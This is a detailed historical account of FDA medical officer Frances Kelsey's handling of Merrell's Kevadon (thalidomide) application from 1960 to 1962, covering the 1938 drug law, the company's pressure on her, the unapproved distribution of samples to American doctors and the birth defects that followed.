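# Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve Kevadon (thalidomide) at the FDA, 1960–62

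## What was Kevadon, and what power did the FDA have over it in 1960?

Kevadon was the William S. Merrell Company's planned US brand name for thalidomide, a sedative and sleeping pill. West Germans had been buying the drug since 1957, and in September 1960 Merrell, a Cincinnati company that was part of the drug maker Richardson-Merrell, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear it for the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician reviewing the application, repeatedly found it incomplete. It was still pending in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to a wave of severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. According to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015), thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962. Very few of them were American. Kelsey's refusal has since become the standard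 example of a regulator withholding approval, and people who want governments to license advanced AI now cite it too.

In strict legal terms, Kelsey never refused Kevadon. Her action was narrower and depended on a 1938 statute that gave the FDA less power than most retellings suggest.

### A sedative with no known lethal dose

Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company that made penicillin, synthesised thalidomide in 1954. In animal tests, according to the review *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the drug brought on sleep, left no hangover the next day and killed almost no animals even at high doses. The low death rate made its reputation, because people died from overdoses of the usual sedatives of the time, barbiturates such as phenobarbital.

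Grünenthal then assumed that its results in animals would hold for people. Its 1956 leaflets recommended thalidomide for a wide range of complaints, including irritability, poor concentration, stomach disorders, premature ejaculation and tuberculosis, and encouraged pregnant women to take it. Over-the-counter sales in West Germany began in October 1957 under the name Contergan, and Britain followed in April 1958 with Distaval, according to *Saving Marilyn*, by the medical defence organisation MDDUS. FDA histories date the drug's introduction to 1956, the year of the leaflets. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* points out that West Germany had no effective drug law at the time, so Grünenthal faced few barriers to selling the drug.

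By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Doctors found that the drug also relieved nausea, and many gave it to women with morning sickness, sometimes from free sample packets. According to Vargesson, companies eventually sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that it was on sale in about two dozen of those countries when Merrell, which held the American licence from Grünenthal, applied to the FDA.

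Accounts differ on what Merrell wanted to sell Kevadon for. HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026) describes an application for a tranquilizer and a morning-sickness treatment. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* also lists morning sickness among the recommended uses, and says the company hoped to sell the drug over the counter. The FDA's history posters, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, say Merrell applied on 12 September 1960 to sell Kevadon "as a sedative", and a second FDA history gives the same account.

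The FDA version is better supported. Kelsey's *Autobiographical Reflections*, an oral history published by the agency, calls the drug a sleeping pill throughout. By her account, pregnancy came up only in 1961, and Merrell's one study in pregnant women covered the last months, when the aim was to make them more comfortable. Morning sickness occurs mostly in the first months, so a company seeking approval to treat it would have needed evidence from early pregnancy, and a reviewer would have asked for that evidence at once. The Embryo Project's list of uses also shares odd entries with Grünenthal's old leaflets, including premature ejaculation and tuberculosis, so some of it may have come from Germany. This evidence all dates from after the event, but it comes from the agency that held the file and the woman who read it.

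### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

The law that Merrell had to satisfy grew out of an earlier drug disaster. Sulfanilamide, a German drug of the early 1930s, was one of the first that could cure bacterial infections, but patients had to swallow large, unpleasant pills. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company brought out a pink, cherry-flavoured liquid version. Because sulfanilamide does not dissolve in water or alcohol, the company's chemists used diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. They checked the liquid's taste and colour but did not test it on animals, and 107 people died.

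Almost none of this was illegal. The existing law, from 1906, covered adulteration and some labelling but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it, as the FDA historian John Swann explained in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Massengill's only offence was calling the drug an "elixir", a word the rules reserved for solutions in alcohol. Bills to replace the 1906 law had been stalled for years when the deaths prompted Congress to act. President Roosevelt signed the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) on 25 June 1938.

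Section 505 of the Act, which the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018) reproduces in full, barred anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an "effective" application. The company had to supply full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of the manufacturing, samples if the government wanted them, and the proposed label. The FDA could block the application on four grounds:

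- The company had not done adequate safety tests.
- The tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe.
- The manufacturing controls were too weak to guarantee its purity and strength.
- The agency had "insufficient information" to tell whether the drug was safe.

The last ground was a generous one. An official who merely did not know enough could lawfully object, without having to prove any danger.

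The list does not include whether the drug worked. The FDA did sometimes demand proof of effectiveness for drugs against deadly conditions such as cancer when a good treatment already existed, reasoning that a useless drug is unsafe if it displaces a useful one. That argument would have been hard to make about a sleeping pill. Congress did not add "and effectiveness" beside "safety" in the law until October 1962, in *Public Law 87-781* (1962).

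The Act also required Kevadon to be safe under the conditions that its labelling recommended or suggested, which is why the dispute over morning sickness matters. Fetal safety would clearly have been part of the review if the label had recommended the drug for nausea in early pregnancy, but with a label for sleeplessness, it was up to the reviewer to consider that pregnant women also have trouble sleeping.

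### How the sixty-day rule worked

Under the 1938 law, a company had to file an application before selling a new drug, but the FDA did not have to approve it. If the government sent no written notice before the sixtieth day after filing, the application took effect automatically and the company could begin selling. *Part II* of the FDA's official history slightly overstates the law's requirements when it describes them as "pre-market approval of all new drugs".

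Merrell filed its application on 12 September 1960, and the sixtieth day after that was 11 November. This suited the company, which was hoping for approval before the holidays. *Keeping watch*, in the University of Chicago Magazine, quotes Kelsey as calling the holidays "apparently the season for sedatives and hypnotics".

The Act gave the FDA two ways to keep an application from taking effect on schedule. It could write to the company and postpone the effective date, but to no later than 180 days after filing, which for Kevadon was 11 March 1961. It could also issue a formal order of refusal, but only after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and the company could then challenge the order in federal court.

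In practice, reviewers relied on a third method that section 505 does not mention. They wrote to the company that its application was incomplete and listed what was wrong with it. The legal reasoning seems to have been that the sixty days ran from the filing of an application, and a file without the required contents did not count as an application. Such a letter needed no hearing, and the company could not appeal it in court because the Act allowed appeals only against formal orders. When the company sent in more material, a new sixty-day period began. Kevadon's history fits this reading because the application was still open in March 1962, a year after the 180-day limit on a single filing would have run out.

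Reviewers could hold up a drug by sending letters that called its application incomplete, for as long as they kept finding real deficiencies, but they had to identify deficiencies each time, before the deadline. Kelsey remembered a "prod" on the fifty-ninth day of every application, to make sure that a letter had gone out if anyone was worried. There was always the fear that somebody would be "asleep at the switch" and miss the deadline, which she understood had happened once. Etiquette also required the letters to be specific, and it "was not sporting" to hold back an objection until the last moment just to gain another sixty days.

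Missing the deadline would have let the application take effect and shifted the burden of proof to the FDA. Until then, the company had to show that its drug was safe. Afterwards, the FDA could suspend sales only if it held a hearing and found that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe, or that the application contained a false statement. Kelsey called withdrawal "quite a tedious procedure" and preferred to have every problem resolved before a drug went on sale.

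### Who read the applications

A new drug application had three parts. The chemistry part covered what the drug was, how the company made it, how stable it was and how the company would keep batches consistent. The pharmacology part contained the animal studies. In some, researchers gave single doses to a large group of animals to find the LD50, the dose that killed half of them. Thalidomide looked very good on this kind of test. In others, researchers fed animals the drug for long periods, with at least one dose high enough to do harm, so that doctors would know what to watch for. The clinical part contained reports from physicians who had tried the drug on patients.

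A different specialist read each part of the application, and any one of the three could hold it up alone. For Kevadon, they were the chemist Lee Geismar, the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama and the medical officer, Kelsey, who reviewed the human evidence and signed the letters to the company. They belonged to three separate divisions, and Oyama worked in another building.

The FDA had about twelve or thirteen medical officers for new drugs, some of them half-time. The pay was low for a physician, and few liked desk work, so the agency relied on young doctors who were starting a practice in town and could spare half a day. Other officers left for jobs at the drug companies whose applications they had been reading. But the files were small by later standards. Merrell's ran to four volumes, each about the size of a big-city telephone book, while later applications could fill 150 or 200.

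The system was weakest in its control of drugs that were not yet on sale. Section 505(i) ordered the government to exempt drugs meant "solely for investigational use by experts qualified by scientific training", since gathering safety evidence required giving the drug to people. The statute did not limit the number of doctors or patients. Before 1962, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, companies could distribute an investigational drug freely to qualified investigators if they labelled it as investigational. They also did not have to send the FDA their studies from the start, which became a requirement later. The agency could therefore delay a drug's sale without knowing how many Americans were already taking it, as happened with Kevadon, which Merrell gave to more than a thousand doctors.

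### The newest medical officer

Kelsey was unusually well prepared to review Kevadon, mostly by accident. Born on Vancouver Island in 1914, she went to the University of Chicago in 1936 to work under Eugene Geiling, who was setting up its pharmacology department. The next year the FDA, which lacked the laboratories to do it alone, asked Geiling to find out what in Elixir Sulfanilamide was killing people. Kelsey observed groups of rats that were each given sulfanilamide, the solvent diethylene glycol, the flavouring, or the product as sold. In every group that received diethylene glycol, the rats' urine turned red, dwindled and stopped as their kidneys failed, and they died. She concluded that testing on a few rats would have prevented the disaster.

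During the war, Geiling's group joined a national search for malaria drugs that screened more than 14,000 compounds. On the side, Kelsey and her colleague F. Ellis Kelsey, whom she married in 1943, studied how rabbits break down quinine. An adult rabbit's liver does this very quickly. They found that pregnant rabbits broke it down less well, and that embryos could not break it down at all until after birth. Others had already shown something similar, but Kelsey now knew from her own experiments that offspring may not be able to handle a drug that their mother handles easily.

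Kelsey earned a medical degree in 1950 and reviewed papers for the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for two years. Many were poor, and those she and her colleagues rejected kept appearing in other journals. The reviewers began an informal list of the names that recurred. Eight years later, at the FDA, she found many of the same names on the clinical studies that companies submitted to support their drugs.

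In 1952 the couple moved to the University of South Dakota, where her husband took over the pharmacology department. Its previous head had died not long after one of the department's trials of morphine-like drugs killed two volunteers. Kelsey later wrote that the volunteers' deaths had shown the need for control over investigational drugs. She taught, did research and stood in for country doctors until the FDA offered her a job.

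Kelsey started on 1 August 1960 and spent her first month learning what each part of the agency did. Then her supervisors gave her two applications, one for an enema called Lavema and one for Kevadon. They picked Kevadon for her because she was new and it looked "very easy". She remembered their reasoning as "There will be no problems with sleeping pills."

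## Why did Kelsey keep refusing, and how did Merrell press her?

When Kelsey first refused to approve Kevadon, she and the other two reviewers objected that Merrell had not shown it to be safe. At that point she had no evidence that it was dangerous.

### The first round

Lee Geismar, the chemist, had trained in Germany and could read the German reports that much of the application relied on. She caught mistakes in Merrell's translations, though Kelsey was not sure they mattered much. Geismar also noted omissions that made it hard to determine the drug's composition and strength, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history by the Washington public broadcaster WETA. Some questions about the chemistry were still unresolved on 6 January 1961, when Joseph Murray, the bacteriologist who handled Merrell's dealings with the FDA, visited her.

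Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, questioned the drug's main selling point, its apparent safety. Animals could swallow very large doses of thalidomide without harm, but they absorbed it poorly. If little of the drug reached their blood, their survival was weak evidence that it was safe for a person who absorbed more. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, published in August 1962, reported that Kelsey was puzzled because this sleeping pill did not put animals to sleep. Accounts of Grünenthal's own tests differ on whether it did, but the puzzle led her to wonder how else animals and people might respond differently.

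The human evidence, which was Kelsey's part of the file, was poor. Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, and she thought most were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The company's claims were "too glowing" for that kind of support. According to UChicago Medicine, she later told an interviewer that "this couldn't be the perfect drug with no risk". She thought the evidence was weak because thalidomide had sold so well in Europe that Merrell probably expected no trouble and had not looked for the best investigators.

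She sent the first incomplete letter on 10 November 1960, the fifty-ninth day. According to the transcript of Scientific American's podcast *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she objected that the animal and human studies were incomplete, that Merrell had not looked at long-term safety, and that parts of the file were inconsistent or confusing. The podcast also credits the idea to Barbara Moulton, a former FDA doctor who had testified to the Senate about the agency's failings and who reportedly told Kelsey about a little-known "loophole" that let a reviewer stall. Moulton may well have given that advice, but the method was hardly a secret, since by Kelsey's account the agency's chemists taught new medical officers how to write such letters and which sections of the law to cite.

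Murray telephoned before the letter reached him, and again the next day to say its contents distressed him. Merrell sent more material on 9 December, and in mid-December he and a colleague came to Washington to present new data, which did not persuade Kelsey. On 28 December she rang Murray because the company's local representative had dropped off only one copy of some further papers. According to her memo of the call, which appears in *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (Essinger and Koutzenko, 2019), Murray told her the papers were for her personal attention and not for the application. She explained that personal submissions caused delay and confusion. He then pressed for an early conference because Merrell was anxious to start selling and had to prepare its salesmen, but Kelsey wrote that she "made no commitments."

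The December material included a study of rats given radioactively labelled thalidomide. Such labels let researchers follow a drug through the body, so the study appears to have been Merrell's answer to Oyama's question about absorption. Kelsey showed the material to her husband, Ellis Kelsey, by then a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health. In a memo of 30 December, he wrote that the company had described the procedure inadequately or not at all, and that the data proved only that rats did not excrete all of the drug unchanged. He called a comparison with glutethimide, another sedative, "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". He also singled out the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, saying that no other substance could be described that way. He was not a neutral reviewer, as his tone shows, but a study without a usable description of its method could not establish how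 much of the drug the rats had absorbed.

### Four patients in Scotland

At the end of January 1961 or soon after, Kelsey came across a letter headed "Is Thalidomide to Blame?" in the 31 December issue of the *British Medical Journal*, which a mail strike had delayed. It was from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland. According to Scientific American, Florence had four patients who had each taken thalidomide every night for more than a year. They had prickling or numbness that began in the feet and moved to the hands, along with cold extremities, leg cramps and poor muscle control. They improved markedly when he stopped the drug. The condition was peripheral neuritis, damage to the nerves of the hands and feet, and in some patients it turned out to be permanent. Kelsey did not think a simple sleeping pill should do that, and the FDA drafted a letter asking Merrell for more information and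 more proof of safety.

Murray had been telephoning through February without mentioning neuritis. When he called again on 23 February, Kelsey waited to see whether he would bring it up, then asked him about it. He said he had seen Florence's letter recently, and did not seem very worried. But a week earlier he had written urgently to Distillers, the British distributor, to find out what it knew. Florence had contacted the company in February 1959, and by August 1960, the month before Merrell applied to the FDA, Distillers had put a warning on its labels. Grünenthal added one in Germany the same year.

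Murray met Kelsey and her supervisor, Ralph Smith, and afterwards claimed to have convinced her that Merrell had first learned of the problem from the journal. Kelsey commented that, if so, the company's intelligence was very poor. Murray then went to Europe to investigate. On his return he reported that the side effect was not particularly serious and might come from a bad diet, perhaps a lack of vitamins, since it was more common in some regions than in others. Kelsey never saw that explanation in the medical literature. The FDA asked for documentation and told Merrell to ask its American investigators about patients who had taken the drug for about four months or longer. Merrell's list of investigators left out most of the doctors who had the drug, but the inquiries still turned up several more cases.

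In April the company argued instead that thalidomide was safer than the barbiturates it would replace because nobody could commit suicide with it. Kelsey saw some truth in this, since many people who take an overdose hope to be found in time, and most could survive a large number of thalidomide tablets. But this advantage was not evidence of how the drug affected people who took it every night as directed, and she did not think it outweighed the known danger or the unknown ones.

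Kelsey sent Murray her sharpest letter in May, on the 25th by her account and on the 5th according to UChicago Medicine. She told him that the burden of proving the drug safe lay with the applicant, and that the FDA was concerned that he had apparently known about the neuritis in England without having "forthrightly disclosed" it. Murray telephoned Smith and called the letter "somewhat libelous". He asked whether Merrell was dealing with Dr. Kelsey personally and, if so, whether the letter could be reconsidered. Smith told him that the agency backed her.

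Murray's inquiry to Distillers fits his story, because a company that already knew about the neuritis would have had little reason to ask. Kelsey accepted that a drug firm's foreign operations could be quite separate from its American ones. The FDA later investigated very thoroughly whether Merrell had been negligent over the side effect and, as she recalled, "could not establish anything". But the urgency of Murray's inquiry is hard to reconcile with how lightly he treated the subject on the telephone a week later. The evidence supports a complaint that he withheld a safety warning in February 1961 until Kelsey asked him about it, but it does not show that Merrell concealed nerve damage when it applied in September 1960.

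### From nerve damage to pregnancy

The neuritis led Kelsey and her colleagues to ask about pregnancy. Taking thalidomide for a few months could cause severe nerve damage in an adult. A woman might take a mild sedative on and off throughout her pregnancy, exposing the fetus for as long as nine months. The fetus would also lack the mature liver enzymes and kidneys that help an adult get rid of a drug. Nobody knew whether thalidomide harmed a fetus, but a drug that injured adult nerves might well injure a developing child.

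Several recent cases had made the FDA alert to the risks drugs posed to fetuses and newborns. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and a vitamin K preparation had harmed newborns. Some women given steroid hormones to prevent miscarriage had borne daughters with partly masculinised bodies. The agency's paediatricians were drafting guidelines on drug safety in infants. Kelsey had also studied quinine in pregnant rabbits during the war, and Time traced her suspicion to that research. She gave more weight to a growing view within the agency that treating a pregnant woman meant "exposing, in fact, two people to the drug".

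Kelsey had no forewarning of what thalidomide was doing in Europe. She was not thinking of missing arms or legs, and she later said that the FDA's objections had been "really on theoretical grounds". Her theory was partly wrong, because she worried about long exposure. The limb defects come from exposure during a window of about two weeks that opens roughly three weeks after fertilisation, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, and a single tablet in that window may be enough. But she asked what happened when women took the drug throughout pregnancy, and good records of that would have had to include those two weeks.

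Merrell answered that it knew of no problems. Its only study in pregnant women covered the last months, when the drug could no longer harm the fetus's limbs. This was presumably the trial that Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, published in June 1961. His paper concluded that thalidomide was a safe and effective sleeping aid in late pregnancy. Nulsen later admitted under oath that Merrell's director of clinical research, a friend of his, had written it. Nulsen had given him the results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf. Kelsey knew none of this in 1961. She objected only that a few weeks of use could not show whether the drug was safe for nine months. The company was unwilling to pay for a longer study and offered to put a warning on the label instead.

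### Calls, visits and complaints

By the spring and summer of 1961, others from Merrell had joined Murray in pressing Kelsey. They "came to Washington, it seemed, in droves", she told *Life* magazine in 1962 (quoted in Warsh 2018, *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science*). They wrote and telephoned "as often as three times a week". They also called and visited her superiors, to whom Murray had started complaining in January. "Most of the things they called me, you wouldn't print," she said. The three calls a week are her recollection of the busiest period, not a count from the FDA's files, so applying that rate to all fourteen months would exaggerate the total. But the dated contacts alone make a long list. Merrell had good reason to hurry, with five tons of thalidomide waiting in American warehouses. It had missed the Christmas season of 1960 and was in danger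 of missing the next one.

Such visits were normal at the time. Before Kelsey arrived, reviewers had commonly gone to lunch with company men at expensive restaurants, and firms took easy access to FDA staff for granted. Winton Rankin, who became an assistant commissioner in 1961, thought companies had every right to argue their case as forcefully as they could. But in the National Library of Medicine's *Winton Rankin* (1974), an oral history interview, he agreed with Moulton that there had been too much "running up and down the halls", and said that Merrell had put Kelsey under "terrific pressure". He would rather have had reporters looking over the reviewer's shoulder than keep the reviewer anonymous, because he thought publicity would restrain the companies.

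Kelsey was milder about Merrell's pressure than most of the people who have told her story. She thought it understandable that a company would want to sell a drug it had spent years on, and said she had always accepted that industry would bully reviewers. According to a popular anecdote, her superiors told her, "If you can't stand the heat, get out of the kitchen!" She could not remember anyone saying this, but they had conveyed that pressure was part of the job. She took them to mean pressure in general more than Merrell's.

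Probably in 1962, after the company had withdrawn its application, Merrell officials came to ask Kelsey whether their representative had treated her harshly. In a memo to her superiors about that meeting, she pointed out that a reviewer under pressure could escape it by quitting or by choosing "to yield to the pressure", so the agency ought to pay attention when certain companies applied too much. She said later that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written such a memo, but it was sensible. Although Smith had backed her in May, a less stubborn reviewer could have ended the calls at any time by letting sixty days go by.

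### How close Kevadon came to approval

In early September 1961 Merrell brought clinical investigators it had chosen for their support to a meeting with the FDA. Kelsey found such meetings "quite an ordeal", because the visitors tended to arrive thinking the agency was obstructive. Then somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. By her account, the question ended the criticism, because the investigators could see that there were no data to answer it.

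The conference did not end the application. Kelsey recalled that somebody, probably at the conference, suggested releasing the drug with a statement that its safety in pregnancy had not been established. The FDA had accepted such disclaimers before. Kelsey asked for case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy. Murray replied that so many people had used the drug that any problems would already have come to light. By then, doctors in Germany were seeing an unusual number of babies with phocomelia, in which limbs are missing or severely shortened, but they had not yet connected it with thalidomide. Like Murray, some of them were reassured by the apparent lack of harm abroad. They believed that Americans were taking the drug widely, and took the lack of an American epidemic as a sign that it was not the cause.

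On 26 September Murray called again to get a date for Kevadon's release. According to the memo that Essinger and Koutzenko quote, Kelsey told him she was worried about the drug's effect on a fetus. She also objected that the company's material did not mention the "objective findings" in peripheral neuritis, meaning signs a doctor could observe. Murray wanted to print his brochures in October so the drug could be on sale by Christmas. He asked whether he could take down her changes over the telephone, or bring the text in for her to approve on the spot. She refused both and told him to use the usual channels. She said the FDA would get to it as soon as possible, but she could promise nothing.

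Kelsey seems to have been open to approving Kevadon if Merrell met the FDA's demands. She recalled that the FDA was more concerned about neuritis than about pregnancy, that Merrell was willing to put both on the label, and that "for one reason or another, they never quite satisfied our demands". WETA's account is more absolute, describing her as holding out for case histories and data, whatever warnings Merrell offered. By the autumn of 1961 the two sides were discussing the wording of a brochure, and Merrell might have had its approval before Christmas if it had taken more care over the wording.

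A warning would probably not have protected many women, because the dangerous weeks begin at about the time a woman first misses a period. But if the FDA had approved Kevadon in October 1961, the drug would have been on sale for less than two months before the news came from Germany. If the application had taken effect on schedule in November 1960, Americans would have been buying it for a year by then. Most of the protection came from Kelsey's earlier letters, which she wrote because of poor studies, imprecise chemical data and reports of numbness in the feet, before anyone had asked about pregnancy.

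Kelsey's demands were specific and changed as she learned more. She never gave a final yes or no, but a letter declaring the application incomplete did not require one. The drug industry later blamed the delay on indecision, claiming that she could not make up her mind and so never got around to approving the drug. Rankin described this explanation and rejected it. He was defending a colleague, but the correspondence supports him. Kelsey's own summary in 1962, quoted by WETA, was that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

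### The withdrawal

Grünenthal told Merrell on 29 November 1961 that it was taking thalidomide off the German market, and Murray telephoned Kelsey with the news the next day. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, he said he hoped the link with birth defects was an unfortunate coincidence, and told her that Merrell was sending someone to Germany to find out more. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised. The FDA had wanted to make sure this kind of thing would not happen, but had no particular reason to believe it would.

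Merrell stopped its American trials while it waited for better information, and on 5 December sent a warning to some of the doctors who had the drug. But it kept its application open for another three months and maintained that the association with birth defects was false. Kelsey did not find the wait surprising. Doctors are often unsure at first whether a drug has caused a reported harm, and only short notes about the deformities had been published before about February 1962.

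Merrell formally withdrew the application on 8 March 1962. By UChicago Medicine's count, Kelsey had already sent back four versions for lack of evidence, and the company was on its fifth attempt. The FDA never issued a final order refusing Kevadon, and Kelsey knew of nothing to suggest that the agency had asked for the withdrawal. She believed that Merrell acted on its own once it was finally convinced that the drug was to blame. As she remembered it, the company still asked to continue three kinds of study, one of them in cancer, where it thought there would be no such hazard.

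## How did about 20,000 Americans get an unapproved drug, and what harm followed?

While Kelsey kept Kevadon out of pharmacies, Merrell gave it away under the 1938 Act's exemption for drugs being tested. By the spring of 1962, more than 1,200 American doctors had received it, but few of them were doing useful tests.

### Samples in place of trials

Merrell was the second American company to try thalidomide on patients. Grünenthal first licensed the drug to Smith, Kline & French, which had it from 1956 to 1958, according to US Thalidomide Survivors' *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a history by people who believe the drug injured them before birth. Smith, Kline & French's trial was smaller than Merrell's, and FDA investigators later concluded that it was legal, according to The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020). Merrell got its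 licence in 1958 and was handing out samples by 1959.

Kelsey recalled that a few dozen doctors worked with the drug for a long time and reported findings that Merrell put in its application. The company told the other doctors that Kevadon was about to come on the market and that they need not bother much about keeping records. In 1962 the FDA obtained Merrell's instructions to the salesmen who visited doctors. Merrell had told them that approval was practically certain, and their visits were meant to get doctors used to the drug. In a memo of 2 October 1962, which US Thalidomide Survivors quotes, an FDA official concluded from the salesmen's manual that Merrell was running a "physician's sample promotion scheme rather than a bonafide investigational program".

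Ralph Weilerstein, an FDA medical officer, visited a division of Richardson-Merrell that September and found that the company had hired influential doctors to vouch for thalidomide. It had also helped researchers with their articles "almost to the extent of ghost writing for them". So the paper that Merrell's research director wrote for Nulsen, the Cincinnati obstetrician, was probably not the only one the company ghostwrote.

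Even the trials in the application produced little evidence. Merrell reported on 1,589 American patients, according to Lost Women of Science's *The Devil in the Details* (2024), but often omitted their doses or how long they took the drug. One doctor summarised his results in 30 people with insomnia and 15 psychiatric inpatients. He mentioned rashes, vomiting and convulsions in a few of them, but without a comparison group he could not show whether the drug was responsible. About 20,000 Americans eventually received thalidomide, so Merrell's application covered fewer than one in twelve of them.

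Most patients had no way of knowing that the drug was experimental. They probably did not see the investigational label, and Kelsey said many of the doctors did not understand the drug's status themselves. At a Senate hearing in August 1962, Senator Jacob Javits asked the FDA commissioner, George Larrick, whether a patient might receive an experimental drug without consenting. Larrick replied, "That is up to the doctor, what he does with his patient," according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

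Samples therefore spread well beyond the doctors on Merrell's list. Some doctors gave them to colleagues, who passed them on again. In North Carolina, FDA inspectors found a doctor who had been taking thalidomide himself and prescribing it to his wife. They also reported that a nurse who might have had access to the drug at work had given birth to a baby without arms or legs. In another case, a doctor prescribed it to a man who gave it to his pregnant daughter.

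### The missing names

During the neuritis inquiry of 1961, Merrell gave the FDA a list of only thirty or forty investigators. Kelsey later thought the FDA's wording had given the company an excuse, because the FDA had asked about long-term patients, and a doctor with a few sample bottles could fall outside that request. Merrell took advantage of the wording, but the FDA had also failed to ask who had been sent tablets.

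In December 1961, after Grünenthal had stopped German sales, Merrell warned only 37 doctors about birth defects, according to Scientific American, or about 3 per cent of those who had the drug. These were the doctors Merrell had listed in its application, so Kelsey and her colleagues assumed that every doctor with Kevadon had been warned. In February 1962 Merrell wrote to doctors again, maintaining that there was no "positive proof" against thalidomide. Time ran an article on the birth defects that month and gave the drug's American brand name, but few readers seem to have connected it with pills they had at home.

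The FDA got its first clue from Merrell's March letter withdrawing the application. As Kelsey remembered it, the company wrote that it had notified "active" investigators in December and, in February, everyone who had received the drug. The need for a second notice implied that the first had not reached everyone.

Then Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins, came back from six weeks in Germany, where she had gone to see the deformed babies after a former student wrote that many also had heart defects. On 6 April, Kelsey and John Nestor, an FDA paediatrician who had trained under Taussig, drove to her home in Baltimore. She showed them photographs and case histories. She had learned of an affected baby born in 1959 or earlier and of a rapid rise in cases each year after that. Careful questioning usually revealed that the mothers had taken thalidomide. The defects seemed more common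 among the children of Grünenthal's employees, while the children of American servicemen in Germany seemed to have escaped, and US army hospitals did not use the drug. Taussig, who did not know that American doctors had also been giving out thalidomide, estimated that there were as many as 6,000 cases in Germany alone.

The FDA asked Merrell for a complete list on 11 April and received one with more than a thousand names on 25 April. Merrell also sent copies of its form letters. The letter to all recipients was dated 20 March, a month later than the company had previously indicated.

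### The recall and the inspectors

Nearly three months later, on 20 July, E. R. Beckwith, apparently speaking for Merrell, told Larrick that the company had completed a recall. Time, however, reported that Merrell had called back all its tablets in March. Kelsey did not know whether the recall had involved visits to doctors or only letters. By then other FDA staff had taken over the matter, and she had gone back to reviewing applications, though she had also been asking hospitals whether they had seen more babies with phocomelia.

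She defended the delay by saying that a nationwide inspection takes time to organise. That could explain some weeks of it, but the FDA did not order its field offices to interview every doctor until late July, after a front-page story in the Washington Post made thalidomide national news. A woman who conceived in late April could have passed through the whole dangerous period by early June without hearing a warning.

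The order to the field offices described the job as "one of the most important we have had in a long time". On 1 August President Kennedy told women to check their medicine cabinets, but there was no established procedure for handing in pills, according to Real Time 1960s (2022). According to US Thalidomide Survivors, he also said that every doctor, hospital and nurse had been notified, although inspectors had started their visits only the day before. Larrick told Congress that Merrell had acted with "reasonable diligence", which is hard to accept given that only 37 warnings were sent in December.

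Inspectors found many doctors away on holiday. Others denied giving out the drug or refused to talk. More than a third of those interviewed had not tried to contact their patients, and many no longer knew who the patients were.

The totals rose as the visits went on. Earlier estimates had put the number of doctors at around 100, but a count on 30 July found 1,229 in 39 states and the District of Columbia, plus one in Canada, and Time soon reported 1,231. On 7 August the government announced that more than 15,000 people had received thalidomide. Ten days later the FDA raised the figure to nearly 20,000, including 3,760 women of childbearing age, of whom 624 had been pregnant. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia gives "at least 207" pregnant women, which may be an earlier, partial count. The FDA's 624 is the better figure, though it also leaves out any patients the doctors had forgotten.

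HeinOnline traces the usual figure of more than 2.5 million tablets to the record of the Senate hearings. That is about 2,000 tablets per doctor, far more than a casual sample. US Thalidomide Survivors counts about 5 million doses, but that total covers 1956 to 1962 and includes doses from Smith, Kline & French.

### How many babies?

On 7 August the government reported no abnormalities among the babies of women who had taken the drug. Kelsey told a Canadian interviewer much the same six days later. By 17 August the FDA knew of three abnormal births, but it thought thalidomide had not caused one of them because the mother had taken the drug late in pregnancy. The agency's final count was 17 affected babies, but accounts differ on where their mothers got the drug.

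| Account | Drug from US trials | Drug from abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelsey | 10 | 7 or more | 17 or more |
| US Thalidomide Survivors | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Embryo Project Encyclopedia | 17 | none | 17 |
| Justice Department, 1964 | 1 | not given | not given |

The first two rows nearly agree, and elsewhere in her recollections Kelsey mentions a list of "eight or nine" American cases in the hearing report. Nine also fits Scientific American's account of the American trials, in which two babies were stillborn, one died soon after birth and six were recognised survivors. The Embryo Project wrongly assigns every case to women in the trials.

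Nine is probably too low. Suppose each of the 624 pregnant women took thalidomide for one week, at a random point in a 38-week pregnancy. About 50 of them would have taken it during the two weeks when it damages limbs. HeinOnline cites a risk of birth defects "probably higher than fifty percent" after use in early pregnancy, which would mean about 25 damaged pregnancies. Some of the women took it only in the last months, as in Nulsen's trial, which would lower the figure. Longer use and patients the inspectors never traced would raise it. Some of the damaged pregnancies would have ended in miscarriage, perhaps before the woman knew she was pregnant, as Kelsey pointed out.

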